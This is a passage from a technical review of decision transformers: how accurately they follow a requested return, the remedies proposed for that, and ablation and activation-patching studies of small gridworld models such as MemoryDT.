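A behaviour-cloning control, trained on the same states and actions but without returns, reached the desired ending in 33.3% of episodes when that was the nearby reward and in 66.7% when it was the treasure. The control's small size (595 parameters) doesn't explain this failure. A policy that never receives the request behaves the same way under both requests, so its two success rates cannot add up to more than 100%. The decision transformer's rates add up to 200%, so it must be using the request.

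The control's rates are exactly one third and two thirds, as they would be if it always took the nearby reward from one starting position and went for the treasure from the other two. If the corridor and both policies are deterministic, the 300 episodes contain only three distinct cases. The result is also self-reported, from an individual project without peer review. It clearly demonstrates that a request can select a sequence of several subgoals, but it provides little evidence of how reliably this works in new layouts.

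### Switching outcomes and hitting exact returns

A model can distort a calibration curve by reaching the right outcome at the wrong speed or by reaching the wrong outcome. The obstacle model misses a request of 0.3 by about 0.5, but only its speed is wrong, because it still reaches the goal, which is the only way to earn 0.3. A crash would have been the wrong outcome. That failure is more serious for retargeting, and an average return can hide it. For example, a model that earned 0.8 in half its episodes and −0.2 in the other half would average exactly 0.3, if the task allowed such returns.

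The larger tests mostly use simulated robots that earn a small reward at each step, largely for moving forward. Their returns vary almost continuously, so these tests measure how closely a model can match the requested return. They seldom require the model to choose between separate destinations.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found that ordinary decision transformers follow the requested return poorly. They trained one on Ant, a four-legged robot, using data with a wide range of returns. Whatever return they requested, the remaining request fell in an almost straight line during the episode and ended far below zero. The robot did not slow down as it approached the requested return, and it earned much more than that.

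They attribute the error to attention. Since the weights sum to one, more weight on observations leaves less for returns. In the first layer, the newest observation's attention went mostly to other observations and very little went to returns. This is suggestive, but a small weight can still have a large effect if the vector it multiplies is long. A stronger test is to change the architecture and see whether the error falls.

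Their model runs ordinary attention over observations and actions only, then brings in the returns by two routes:

- An extra attention step lets each observation or action attend only to returns, up to its own timestep. All the attention weight in this step has to go to returns. The model learns how strongly to add the result to the residual stream.
- After each attention or MLP step, the return at the same timestep scales and shifts the vector for that observation or action. For a normalised vector $\hat{x}_t$ and return $R_t$, the result is $(1 + \gamma(R_t)) \odot \hat{x}_t + \beta(R_t)$, where two small networks compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

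For each dataset, Tanaka and colleagues chose seven requests evenly spaced from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of recorded returns and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. They trained three copies of each model and ran 100 episodes per request. The table gives the average absolute error of an ordinary decision transformer, then that of the new model.

| Robot | Medium-replay data | Medium-expert data | Medium data |
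|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 → 3.5 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 37.3 → 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.2 → 1.8 | 17.0 → 10.6 | 36.9 → 36.3 |
| Hopper | 12.2 → 4.4 | 12.9 → 4.8 | 16.3 → 6.5 |
| Walker | 8.1 → 4.0 | 17.2 → 11.0 | 23.6 → 10.8 |

The error falls by about 45% on average. On four Atari games it falls by about two thirds, though one game, Qbert, contributes most of that, and the ordinary model's error there varied enormously between training runs. (The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4% for the two domains, which don't match its own tables.)

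A policy that ignored the request and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6. Both models do worse than that on HalfCheetah with medium data. The new architecture makes the return harder to ignore, but it barely helps in that setting. Overall, it cuts the error by 30% on medium data, compared with 73% on medium-replay.

When one route was removed at a time, scaling and shifting reduced the error more than the extra attention step did. On the medium-replay data, a model with only scaling and shifting had between 19% and 59% of the ordinary model's error, depending on the robot, while a model with only the extra attention step had between 32% and 93%. The Decoupled Decision Transformer also uses a return to scale and shift a hidden state, though only once, after the last layer. These results make it plausible that it would follow low requests better than an ordinary decision transformer.

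### Training the model to respect the order of returns

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) tested several existing models over a wider range of requested returns and found that they hardly responded to the request on HalfCheetah. It proposes Q-Align DT, which changes both the training objective and the architecture.

The method adds a critic, a second network that estimates the return that will follow an action, known as the action's Q-value. During training, the program adds a random amount $\delta$ to every return in the context window and compares the model's new action $a^\delta$ with its original action $a$. If $\delta$ is positive, the critic should rate the new action at least as highly as the original, and if $\delta$ is negative, no more highly. When the order is wrong, the program adds a penalty of

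$$|Q(s, a^\delta) - Q(s, a)|$$

There is no penalty when the order is right. The program also trains the critic on actions that the model chooses under raised requests, so that the critic learns about behaviour better than that in the average recording.

This penalty enforces an order, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. A model that ignored the requested return would choose the same action for both requests and incur no penalty, so the penalty cannot by itself make an insensitive model sensitive. Sensitivity has to come from imitating the data, the interaction with the critic, or the architecture. Q-Align DT also applies a small convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, before attention. Removing this convolution raised the error from 9.2 to 14.2 on the medium datasets and left the highest achievable score almost unchanged.

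The tests covered requested returns across the whole benchmark scale at intervals of 100 raw reward points, with 30 rollouts per request. The error is the root mean square difference between the requested and achieved scores, which penalises large misses more heavily than an average does.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Return-Aligned | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
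| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean of nine robot datasets | 21.4 | 18.6 | 9.0 |

If requests run evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scores 50 has an error of 28.9 on this measure. On the first two datasets, the ordinary model's errors are about the same as those of a model that ignores the request. Q-Align DT improves on both datasets and cuts the mean error by more than half, but the Return-Aligned model is still more accurate on two of the three Hopper datasets.

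The Return-Aligned model had an error of 50.2 in the later test, while Tanaka and colleagues reported 1.8 for the same robot and data, but the two tests used different scales and requested different returns. Tanaka and colleagues stayed within the middle 90% of recorded returns, while the later test covered the full scale of the benchmark. A model can be accurate when the requested returns are like those in its data and far off when they are not.

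High scores don't imply good control either. QT and QCS train the model to choose actions with high Q-values. They are among the best at earning reward, but their mean errors are 34.2 and 32.8, larger than the ordinary decision transformer's. Both methods push behaviour towards the maximum even when the user requests a lower return.

In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make models trained only on the ordinary HalfCheetah data run at particular velocities. They converted each velocity into a requested return by linear interpolation. Q-Align DT scored −142 and an ordinary decision transformer −765, where values closer to zero are better. Prompt-DT, which had trained on the velocity task and received short expert demonstrations, scored −39. This retargeting is useful, but it works because faster running earns more reward in the original task. Requesting a return would not help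 a user who wanted the robot to run in another direction at the same speed and for the same reward.

Neither remedy has a reported calibration result on a task like Memory or the corridor. Q-Align DT also needs extra preparation of the critic when rewards are sparse, as they are in both gridworlds.

### When the data contain the requested return

These results disagree about how well an ordinary model follows the requested return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* found that the request had almost no effect on one robot. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance follows the request closely up to about the best return in the data, then drops sharply. It attributes the unreliability to both data quality and architecture. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*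 (2025) removed the highest-scoring episodes from the Hopper and Walker data and found that an ordinary decision transformer often missed the requested return where examples were scarce. Its own method, which uses a learned verifier to select among candidate actions, came closer to the requested return.

Bloom said that an earlier gridworld model of his seemed to follow requests for returns higher than any in its training data, but he suspected a coincidence.

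The theory of Brandfonbrener and colleagues helps explain why the data matter so much. Even for a perfectly trained model, their guarantee, derived above, holds only if the environment is nearly deterministic and the recorded episodes include some that earned the requested return.

When data is limited, the guarantee also requires the situations the model reaches to be reasonably common in that data. Even then, the part of the error bound that comes from limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. This bound is for the worst case, and real models may learn faster.

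Covering the requested return can be much harder than covering the necessary actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which an agent first chooses between two branches. One pays 1 for each good action and the other pays 0.5, but recorded agents took the good action only 10% of the time on the richer branch and 50% of the time on the poorer one. To earn $k$, an agent needs $k$ good actions on the richer branch and $2k$ on the poorer, so the poorer branch is more likely to have produced that return by a factor of

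$$\frac{0.5^{2k}}{0.1^{k}} = 2.5^k$$

A request for 3 therefore favours the poorer branch by more than 15 to 1. In an episode of $H$ steps, only a request above $H/2$ favours the richer branch, because the poorer one cannot yield that much. At most one recorded episode in $10^{H/2}$ has a return that high, which is one in ten billion for 20 steps.

They found a similar failure in a simulated navigation task. The recorded agent wandered at random, with a bias towards the top right, and the goal was in the centre. In one version, the agent received a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and −1 for each step in the ring around it. Because the ring was larger than the goal, most walks that reached the goal still ended with a negative return. Return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return in this version. The models did well in another version, where the reward rose gradually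 as the agent approached the goal. The recorded movements were the same in both versions, but in the ring version the return did not identify the episodes that had reached the goal.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also argue that return-conditioned models cannot, in general, combine the good half of one recorded episode with the good half of another, even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues' shortest-path example shows that such combinations sometimes happen. For retargeting, it is safer to assume that the data must contain whole episodes that reach the desired outcome. The data behind MemoryDT contain episodes that reach each object, and the corridor model selected both of its recorded rewards.

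### When the requested return depended on luck

More data cannot fix the other main weakness, the preference for lucky gambles that the derivation described. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate it with a choice between a safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles that lose on average. The recorded agent chose each of the three equally often. Among the episodes that returned 1, two thirds had used the safe action, and one third had used a gamble that happened to pay off. That gamble's true average is −2.5. A model with a request of 1 copies these proportions and earns, on average,

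$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The recordings of success leave out all the times the same gamble failed. An unlimited supply of episodes would reproduce the same proportions.

Paster and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Suppose some recorded episodes achieved the goal $z$, and a model has learned the recorded actions perfectly. The model then achieves $z$ consistently if and only if

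$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

In words, knowing that an episode ended in $z$ must not help predict how the environment responded to the agent's actions. In the gambling example it does help, because a return of 1 means the gamble succeeded.

They then tested larger games. In 2048, a decision transformer won about 57% of games at the requested return that worked best. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of five million frames made no difference. Wang and colleagues later reported 0.93 for an ordinary decision transformer under the same reward, so the size of this shortfall evidently depends on the set-up.

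In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of not playing in the rightmost column, and some of the recorded games came from an agent that always played there. This strategy wins only if the opponent fails to block it, so the winning games made it look better than it was. The paper gives two figures for the model's best average return, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table, on a scale where 1 means winning every game. Either way, the model was asked to win and lost some games that a better policy would have won, so it got the outcome wrong and not just the score.

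Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return in the training data with the average return of a group of episodes in which the agent behaved similarly. A network sorts the episodes into groups, with a penalty if the group helps predict the environment's random responses. In the gambling example, all the episodes with a given gamble could form one group and share its poor average, whether they won or lost. The decision transformer learns from these averages, so the user requests an expected return. ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four and won 81% of its games of 2048. Its win rate in 2048 ranged from about 30% to 80% depending on the requested return.

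Luck matters much in only one of the two MiniGrid tasks, Dynamic Obstacles, where a fast recorded run may have depended on an obstacle moving out of the way. Requesting a return of 0.90 could therefore make the model copy a risky dash across the room. Bloom found that the obstacle model succeeds fairly reliably at high requested returns, so lucky runs in the data do not seem to have hurt it much in the room he used, but a more crowded room would be a harder test.

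## Ablation and patching: where the requested return acts

Rollouts show that a requested return can select an outcome, but they don't show which parts of the network turn that number into an action. Bloom looked for those parts by ablation in the obstacle model and by activation patching in MemoryDT. An ablation replaces one component's output with zero or an average value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to measure how much of the difference in behaviour between the runs it accounts for.

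### Only attention can deliver the return

In the obstacle model, only the two attention heads can bring the return to the observation position, because the MLP works on one position at a time. The MLP runs after the heads, so the return can affect it there only through the heads' output.

With two tokens to attend to, a head is simple enough to write out. Let $p$ be the share of its attention that goes to the return position, which leaves $1-p$ for the observation itself. Let $M$ be the product of the two learned matrices that the head applies to any vector it copies, $x_s$ the vector at the observation position, and $u$ the "forward minus right" direction. The head then adds

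$$p\,u^\top M(Rw + b + \tau) + (1-p)\,u^\top M x_s$$

to the difference between the forward and right logits. Because the model has no layer normalisation, that difference is, apart from a constant, exactly the sum of the contributions from the two heads, the MLP and the observation's own vector.

The return enters the formula in two places. It changes the vector that the head copies, through $Rw$, and it also changes $p$, because a head's attention to a position depends on the vector there. For two tokens, the attention formula reduces to

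$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_s R + d_s)}}$$

where $a_s$ and $d_s$ depend on the observation. The same change in the return can therefore shift attention a lot when an obstacle is ahead and very little when the way is clear. This lets a single layer learn a rule such as "don't go forward if the return is high and there is an obstacle in front". *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes the model as a collection of such rules, which it calls trigrams because each one links a return and a feature of the observation to an action.

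### Three ablations in the obstacle model

Joseph Bloom ablated head 0, head 1 and the MLP one at a time and checked how the model behaved towards walls, obstacles and the goal. He replaced each output with its mean, and says that replacing it with zero gave similar results. He illustrates each main finding with one position on the board.

| Component removed | Requested return | Square ahead | Probability of forward before | Probability of forward after |
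|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | goal, approached from above | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | obstacle | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | −1 | goal, approached from the left | about 0 | 0.88 |

The caption of the third figure describes the agent in front of an obstacle, but its heading and the surrounding text describe the goal, so the caption is probably a mistake.

Removing head 0 has the weakest effect. The action that enters the goal then has a probability of about 0.48, compared with 0.24 for turning right and 0.28 for turning left. An agent that always takes the most probable action would therefore enter the goal, while one that samples its actions would turn away slightly more than half the time.

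A commenter found the results surprisingly clear-cut, and Bloom replied that he had not expected such strong localisation either. He saw no strong reason to expect it in larger models, particularly ones with a longer context.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines when a result like this supports a causal claim, using GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. The ablation has to remove the head's output before the layer mixes it with the outputs of the other heads, and the measure needs enough room to change. The effect should also be larger than that of ablating comparable heads, when tested on data not used to find the head.

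The ablations in the table could raise the probability of going forward by a lot, since it started near 0. Bloom's negative findings are harder to judge, such as his claim that head 0 does not encourage the agent to enter the goal at positive returns. If the model already goes forward with a probability close to 1, ablating a head that slightly encourages this would hardly change the probability. His plots of each component's contribution to the logits avoid this problem, because logits have no upper limit.

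The obstacle model also has few comparable heads, since each head has only one neighbour. The best available comparison is between the two approaches to the goal. Removing head 0 lets the agent move forward when it comes from above but not from the left, so the removal does not generally make it move forward more. Bloom did not test his findings on a separate set of positions, and he describes them as a proof of concept, not as rigorous evidence.

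The difference between approaching the goal from above and from the left also suggests that the model has no single mechanism for avoiding it. In both cases the return is −1 and the goal is one step ahead, but different components keep the agent from stepping forward. The goal is always in a corner, so the wall is on a different side of the agent depending on which way it came. Bloom points out that such regularities give the model many ways to recognise the same thing. An edit that changed the agent's response from one direction might therefore not change it from the other.

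The MLP result does not show how the requested return reaches the MLP. The model avoids the goal at −1 and enters it at 0.9, and only the heads can pass the requested return to the MLP, so at least one head must be involved when the agent comes from the left. At −1, the agent still avoids the goal from that side when only head 0 is removed, so either head 1 carries the information or each head can carry it without the other. Ablating head 1, and then both heads together, in that position would distinguish these cases, but Bloom does not report either test.

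### Retargeting or a missing brake

All three ablations make the agent go forward where it would otherwise have turned. Two of them can look like retargeting, because an agent with a request of −1 steps onto the goal and earns a positive reward, and an agent with a request of 0.9 crashes and earns −1. But none of the ablations made the agent turn towards something it had been ignoring.

Bloom's description of the heads is consistent with this. Head 0 holds the agent back from the goal at low returns but doesn't push it toward the goal at high ones. Head 1 holds it back from obstacles at returns of 0 and above but doesn't push it into them at −1. He attributes the attraction to the goal and the avoidance of walls to the observation's vector, which reaches the logits without passing through either head. On this account, the obstacle model tends to go forward unless there is a wall ahead, the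 return determines what else holds it back, and removing a component removes one of these restraints.

The behaviour that real requests produce supports this reading. At a requested return of −1, the intact model avoids the goal but not obstacles. Removing head 1 at 0.9 stops the agent from avoiding obstacles, but nothing in Bloom's results suggests that it makes the agent avoid the goal. The ablated agent would then enter the goal if it reached it and hit any obstacle in its way, a combination that the intact model did not show at −1, 0 or 0.9.

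Complete episodes could show whether removing head 1 gave the agent a new aim of crashing or only removed something that kept it from hitting obstacles. If the agent has a new aim, it should crash about as often as the intact model does at a requested return of −1, even when the route to the goal is clear. Otherwise, it should reach the goal whenever no obstacle blocks the way. Bloom's examples show single decisions and give no crash or success rates for the ablated models. On this evidence, the ablations identify components that the model needs for certain responses, but they don't meet the definition of retargeting.

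### How head 1 stops the agent at an obstacle

The obstacle-avoidance circuit is Bloom's most detailed explanation of any behaviour in the model. It combines the observation's direct contribution with what head 1 attends to and writes.

The direct contribution depends heavily on the model's flawed input format, which treats MiniGrid's object and colour numbers as quantities. For the square directly ahead, the object weight is 0.27 and the colour weight is −0.742, measured along "forward minus right". A grey wall has object number 2 and colour number 5, so it contributes

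$$0.27 \times 2 - 0.742 \times 5 = -3.17$$

which is a strong push against going forward. The table gives the same calculation for the other squares. The last column applies head 1's weights to the same numbers. These weights are −0.864 for the object and 0.168 for the colour, and they measure the effect on the forward logit when the head puts all its attention on the observation.

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Direct effect on forward minus right | Effect of head 1 on forward, at full attention |
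|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.86 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.136 | −4.85 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 | −6.74 |

The direct path strongly detects walls and weakly attracts the agent to the goal. It gives obstacles a value of 0.136, close to that of an empty square. Head 1, by contrast, treats walls much like empty squares but strongly discourages stepping onto an obstacle.

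Bloom attributes the model's much stronger avoidance of walls to the input format. Walls are grey, which happens to have the highest colour number in the task, so a negative colour weight affects them most. For obstacles, the object and colour terms nearly cancel (1.62 − 1.48).

The format makes the task awkward, but it does not force this outcome. With the same object weight and a colour weight of −1.35, the direct path would give −1.08 for an obstacle and 0.81 for the goal, so it could discourage one and encourage the other. A better explanation for its indifference may be that the direct path never receives the return. The model avoids walls at every return Bloom tested, so a path without the return can handle them. Its response to an obstacle has to change with the return, so the heads have to handle it. In the comments under the post, Bloom says that the observation can encourage behaviours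 that don't depend on the return before the model has taken the return into account. A cleaner format later gave him mostly similar results, which also suggests that the numbering was not the main cause.

Head 1's attention determines how much of its output reaches the action. For its attention to the return, Bloom plots weights of −0.244 on the object number of the square ahead and −0.217 on its colour number. Anything other than an empty square therefore shifts attention from the return to the observation, because the attention weights sum to one. The head then copies the vector that discourages going forward, and the MLP amplifies the result.

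If these plotted weights are the ones that multiply $R$ in the formula for $p$, they also suggest how the return controls how much head 1 lowers the forward logit. For an obstacle, $a_s$ would be $-0.244 \times 6 - 0.217 \times 2 = -1.90$. Leaving out every other square and all constants, a return of 0.9 gives $p = 0.15$, so 85% of the attention stays on the observation and head 1 lowers the forward logit by about 4.1. At a return of 0, the reduction is 2.4. At −1, the score changes sign, $p$ rises to 0.87, and the reduction shrinks to 0.6. This fits the observed behaviour, since the model avoids obstacles at returns of 0.9 and 0 but not at −1.

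The calculation is only illustrative. Transformers normally divide attention scores by the square root of the head's width, and Bloom doesn't say whether his plotted weights include that step. For a head 64 wide, the divisor is 8, so the reductions would be 2.7 at a return of 0.9 and 2.1 at −1, which are too close to act as much of a switch. The square ahead is also only one of 49 in the view, and Bloom found many large weights for other squares.

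The circuit doesn't explain why the agent enters the goal at 0.9. Head 1 discourages stepping onto the goal even more than stepping onto an obstacle, because the goal's object number is higher. The direct path favours the goal over an obstacle by only about 1.3, while head 1 at full attention disfavours it by 1.9. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is for forward minus right and the other for forward alone, but something else probably contributes, possibly the walls around the goal's corner or the MLP.

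### What the figure of 1.13 measures

Bloom also reasons that the agent becomes more likely to go forward wherever a head copies the return, because the dot product of the return's vector $w$ with "forward minus right" is about 1.13. When an obstacle draws head 1's attention away from the return, this effect should disappear as well.

The figure of 1.13 does not establish this, because it is the value of $u^\top w$, and the head's learned matrices change $w$ before it reaches the observation position. The return's contribution through a head is $p R\, u^\top M w$, and $u^\top M w$ equals $u^\top w$ only if $M$ leaves the relevant part of $w$ unchanged.

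Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and the requested return is 0.9. If $M$ changed nothing, the return would add $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 1.13 = 0.61$ to the logit difference. If $M$ instead multiplied $w$ by −0.5, the value of 1.13 would stay the same but the contribution would be −0.31, so a higher return would make going forward less likely through this term.

Bloom did account for the head's matrices when he measured what head 1 writes after attending to the observation. The corresponding calculation for the return, $u^\top M w$ for each head, requires only the trained weights. Without it, the evidence that head 1 copies a brake from the observation is much stronger than the evidence that a push from the return is lost.

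Adding $w$ directly to the residual stream at the observation position after the last layer would raise the forward-minus-right difference by 1.13. That edit would bypass the attention heads, so it would act as a general push forward and would not reproduce the effect of requesting a higher return.

### Attention patterns in MemoryDT

MemoryDT has 24 heads in three layers, so the requested return can affect the action through many more routes. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom compares the attention pattern of one first-layer head at two requested returns. The agent has taken four steps and stands at the split. The context has nine slots, with the first real observation, which shows the instruction, in slot 5 and the current one in slot 9.

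When the requested return is 0.90, the observation and action positions attend to observation 5 and not to the returns. When the requested return is 0, the observation positions still attend to observation 5, but every later return and action position attends to return 7. Return 7 is two timesteps old, although Wang and colleagues argue that a model needs only the latest return, and their argument applies in the Memory task.

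The choice of return 7 is odd because all nine returns are equal. In the first layer, their tokens differ only in the vector that marks the timestep, so the head must be using that vector to tell them apart. A request of 0 may make this easier because the term $Rw$ disappears, leaving only the constant and the timestep vector. Layer normalisation then rescales what remains, so differences between timesteps make up more of the head's input. Bloom wrote that he had theories about the pattern and would describe them in his next post, but the October 2023 post is about the instruction instead.

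A large change in attention may have little effect on behaviour. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews 2019 studies of language models in which researchers greatly changed attention patterns without changing the predictions. MemoryDT computes the action at an observation position, and observation positions did not start attending to return 7. The new pattern can affect the turn only if a later layer carries information from the return or action positions to the current observation. The head may also be attending to return 7 because its attention weights must sum to one and it has nothing useful to copy.

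Low attention to the returns can also be misleading. Tanaka and colleagues took it, in the first layer of their robot model, as a sign that the model made little use of them. The MemoryDT head doesn't attend to the returns when the request is 0.90, and its observation positions give return 7 no special attention when the request is 0, yet changing the request changes where the agent goes. Other heads or later layers must supply the information about the request.

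### Patching the instruction and the return

Patching tests an internal activation more directly than an attention map does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what a patching experiment needs: a clean input, a corrupted input that changes the behaviour, a place in the network to patch, and a number that measures the result. The experimenter puts the clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how far the output moves back towards the clean one.

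Bloom measured the left-minus-right logit difference in the layout that produces the "look back", where the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the ball is on the right. The difference was −0.066 in the clean run, so left and right were almost equally probable. He compared the clean run with two corrupted runs.

| | Changed instruction | Changed return |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | key becomes ball in the first observation | all return tokens change |
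| Logit difference in the clean run | −0.066 | −0.066 |
| Logit difference in the corrupted run | −8.275 | −5.096 |
| Where patching restores the difference | at the first observation, then at the current one | gradually, with 0.87 at the MLP in layer 1 |

Information about the instruction starts at observation 5, the only one in which the agent can see the instruction, and moves directly to observation 9, where the network computes the action.

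The model receives nine copies of the return, so patching one copy in an early layer leaves eight corrupted ones that can still affect the action. Bloom describes a kind of "collection" leading up to the MLP in layer 1, the middle of the three layers if numbering starts at 0. Patching that MLP's output restores 0.87 of the difference. This is consistent with the network gathering information from several return positions before using it, but Bloom did not trace the individual routes.

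The figure of 0.87 sounds like an almost complete reversal. The clean and corrupted runs differ by $-0.066 - (-5.096) = 5.03$, so the patched logit difference is

$$-5.096 + 0.87 \times 5.03 \approx -0.72$$

In the corrupted run, a right turn is about 163 times as probable as a left turn, compared with 1.07 times in the clean run. The patch removes most of the bias toward right turns, but a right turn is still about twice as probable as a left turn.

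Even a perfect patch would not have reversed the preference in this layout, because the agent also slightly favors turning right in the clean run. The two requests lead to different objects only because the agent's actions differ after its first right turn. An experimenter would have to keep the patch in place for several steps to see whether it changes the outcome, but Bloom reports only one decision.

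### The labels on the two runs

The post gives the requested return as 0 in the clean run and 0.90 in the corrupted run. This seems to conflict with its own description of the model as undecided at about 0.9 and 88% likely to turn right at 0.

The two statements can't both be correct for the same decision. If the logit difference were −0.066 at a requested return of 0, left would be 0.94 times as probable as right. With right at 88%, left would be at about 82%, and the total would exceed 100%. A difference of −5.096 fits the behavioural report much better. Left would have a probability of about 0.5%, and the remaining 11% or so would go to other actions, which the model uses more when the requested return is 0.

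The instruction experiment points to the same error. Once the instruction is changed to a ball, turning right leads to the matching object and earns the reward, so the model should strongly prefer right at a requested return of 0.90. Bloom labels the experiment as a request for 0 and describes this preference as a failure.

Swapping the labels resolves both conflicts. The requested return would then be 0.90 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the patch would move a model that was heading for the ball most of the way back to the indecision it shows under a high request. The arithmetic stays the same, but the direction of the intervention is the opposite of the one given in the post.

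### The unexplained last layer

Patching the output of the last MLP, in layer 2, restored nothing, which Bloom found strange enough to suspect a mistake. His analysis of the MLP neurons makes the result more surprising. In later layers, more neurons had output weights aligned with the directions for left, right and forward, and the alignment was stronger. The last MLP should therefore be well placed to use information about the return to make the agent turn.

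The result is still possible, because patching an MLP's output replaces only the vector that this MLP adds to the residual stream. If the MLP in layer 1 has already written the change to the stream, the change can reach the logits without the last MLP. The last MLP might then add about the same amount to left minus right in both runs, and patching it would do nothing. Patching the whole residual stream at the current observation after the last layer would have to restore the full difference, because the network computes the logits from that vector alone. If Bloom had patched the whole stream there and still restored nothing, the code would have to contain an error.

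Bloom also worried that patching puts the model in states that did not occur in training. He changed the return at every position to keep each original run consistent, but in the patched run, later components still receive return tokens for one request and an MLP output computed for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a clean activation may not fit a corrupted context, and that several circuits may do the same job, in which case no single patch reveals them all. It recommends combining patching with ablations, patches along specific paths, new inputs and control patches of unrelated activations.

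Bloom planned some of this work. The May 2023 post proposes path patching, which restricts a patch to one route between two components, and the front page of the *Decision Transformer Interpretability* repository lists causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces every activation a proposed explanation treats as irrelevant. The post also proposes three edits that would count as real control over the return's effect: making MemoryDT perform well whatever return the user requests, letting the return matter only when the instruction is a key, and making the agent always look back before choosing.

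### A hint of discrete ranges

Five months later, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* still listed the model's use of the return as future work. It also mentioned unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of return.

Such ranges can't come from the return's embedding, which grows in proportion to $R$. They would have to arise later, in the attention weights or the MLP layers. For instance, one MLP neuron might switch on above a return of 0.2, and another might cancel further growth above 0.3. Together they would produce a signal near zero below 0.2 and constant above 0.3. This would fit MemoryDT's calibration, since the model distinguishes success from failure but does not adjust its speed to match the exact return.

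If the agent responds to ranges of requested return, changing the return within one range would do very little, while a small change across a boundary could send the agent to the other object. An experimenter who found the signal for the range could edit it directly instead of changing the nine return tokens. Bloom and Bailey did not publish the boundaries, the number of ranges or the components that detect them, so their account is not enough to build that edit.

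## Editing the instruction feature in MemoryDT

Bloom and Bailey found an internal signal for the instruction in MemoryDT, but nobody has published the location of its signal for the return. In October 2023, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* described a direction in the model's observation embeddings that separates a key instruction from a ball instruction. Bloom and Bailey then changed the model's input along that direction and measured which way the agent preferred to turn. Their edit changes the network's representation of the object the agent saw at the start and leaves the requested return unchanged.

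### One object seen from several squares

MemoryDT's observation token is a sum of learned vectors, one for each true fact about a square in view. With 49 squares and 20 possible facts per square, the model has 980 such vectors.

Bloom and Bailey write positions as (column, row), counting from zero at the top left, so the agent always stands at (3,6). At the start of an episode, the instruction is directly to the agent's left, at (2,6). Its position in the view changes as the agent moves. If the agent walks four steps and turns around, the instruction is four rows ahead and one column to the right, at (4,2). If it turns left after three steps, the instruction is at (0,5). An agent on the best route never has these views, but the noisy agent in the training data sometimes did.

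The input format presents these sightings as separate facts. To see whether training had related them, Bloom and Bailey compared the learned vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They put the similarities in a grid and used a clustering algorithm to reorder its rows so that similar vectors were next to each other.

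Many vectors resembled no others. These were mostly short ones that training had hardly changed. The vectors for keys and balls had grown among the longest, and three patterns stood out among them:

- The vectors for a key and a ball on the same square tended to point in opposite directions. A square cannot hold both objects.
- Facts that occur together tended to have similar vectors. For example, a key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2) are the two halves of one target layout, as the agent sees it from the start.
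- The vectors for keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2) formed a cluster.

All three facts mean that the agent should go to the key. Co-occurrence within a frame doesn't explain the cluster, because a single instruction object can't be on three squares at once. Bloom and Bailey therefore proposed that the vectors contain a common component meaning "the instruction is a key".

### Extracting the direction

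They looked for this component with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If $\bar e$ is the average of the vectors and $f$ is a direction of length 1, the share of the variance that $f$ explains is

$$\frac{\sum_i \left(f \cdot (e_i - \bar e)\right)^2}{\sum_i \lVert e_i - \bar e \rVert^2}$$

The first principal component is the $f$ that makes this share largest. For six vectors, apparently those for a key and a ball at each of the three squares, it explains about 60%. This component is the instruction feature, and it separates keys from balls whichever square they are on.

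For six vectors of equal length in random directions in a 256-dimensional space, five components would each explain about 20% of the variance. The 60% found here is far higher, but the experimenters had chosen these vectors because they were similar, so a strong first component was likely. Squares outside the set provide better evidence for the feature. Bloom and Bailey measured how much of $f$ each key or ball vector contained and found varying amounts at many squares where an agent might see the instruction. Keys and balls on the same square usually had similar amounts with opposite signs.

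The first two components together explain 85.12% of the variance, which leaves roughly 25% for the second if this figure and the first component's come from the same set of vectors. (The post lists four squares when it gives the combined figure, which would make eight vectors.) The second component partly separates instructions seen from the start from those seen when looking back, but in opposite ways for keys and balls. It is also clearly present at (3,4), where this interpretation does not predict it, and almost absent at (4,3), where an agent that turned around after three steps would see the instruction. Bloom and Bailey did not claim to understand this component. They point out that PCA forces its components to be orthogonal even though the network's features need not be.

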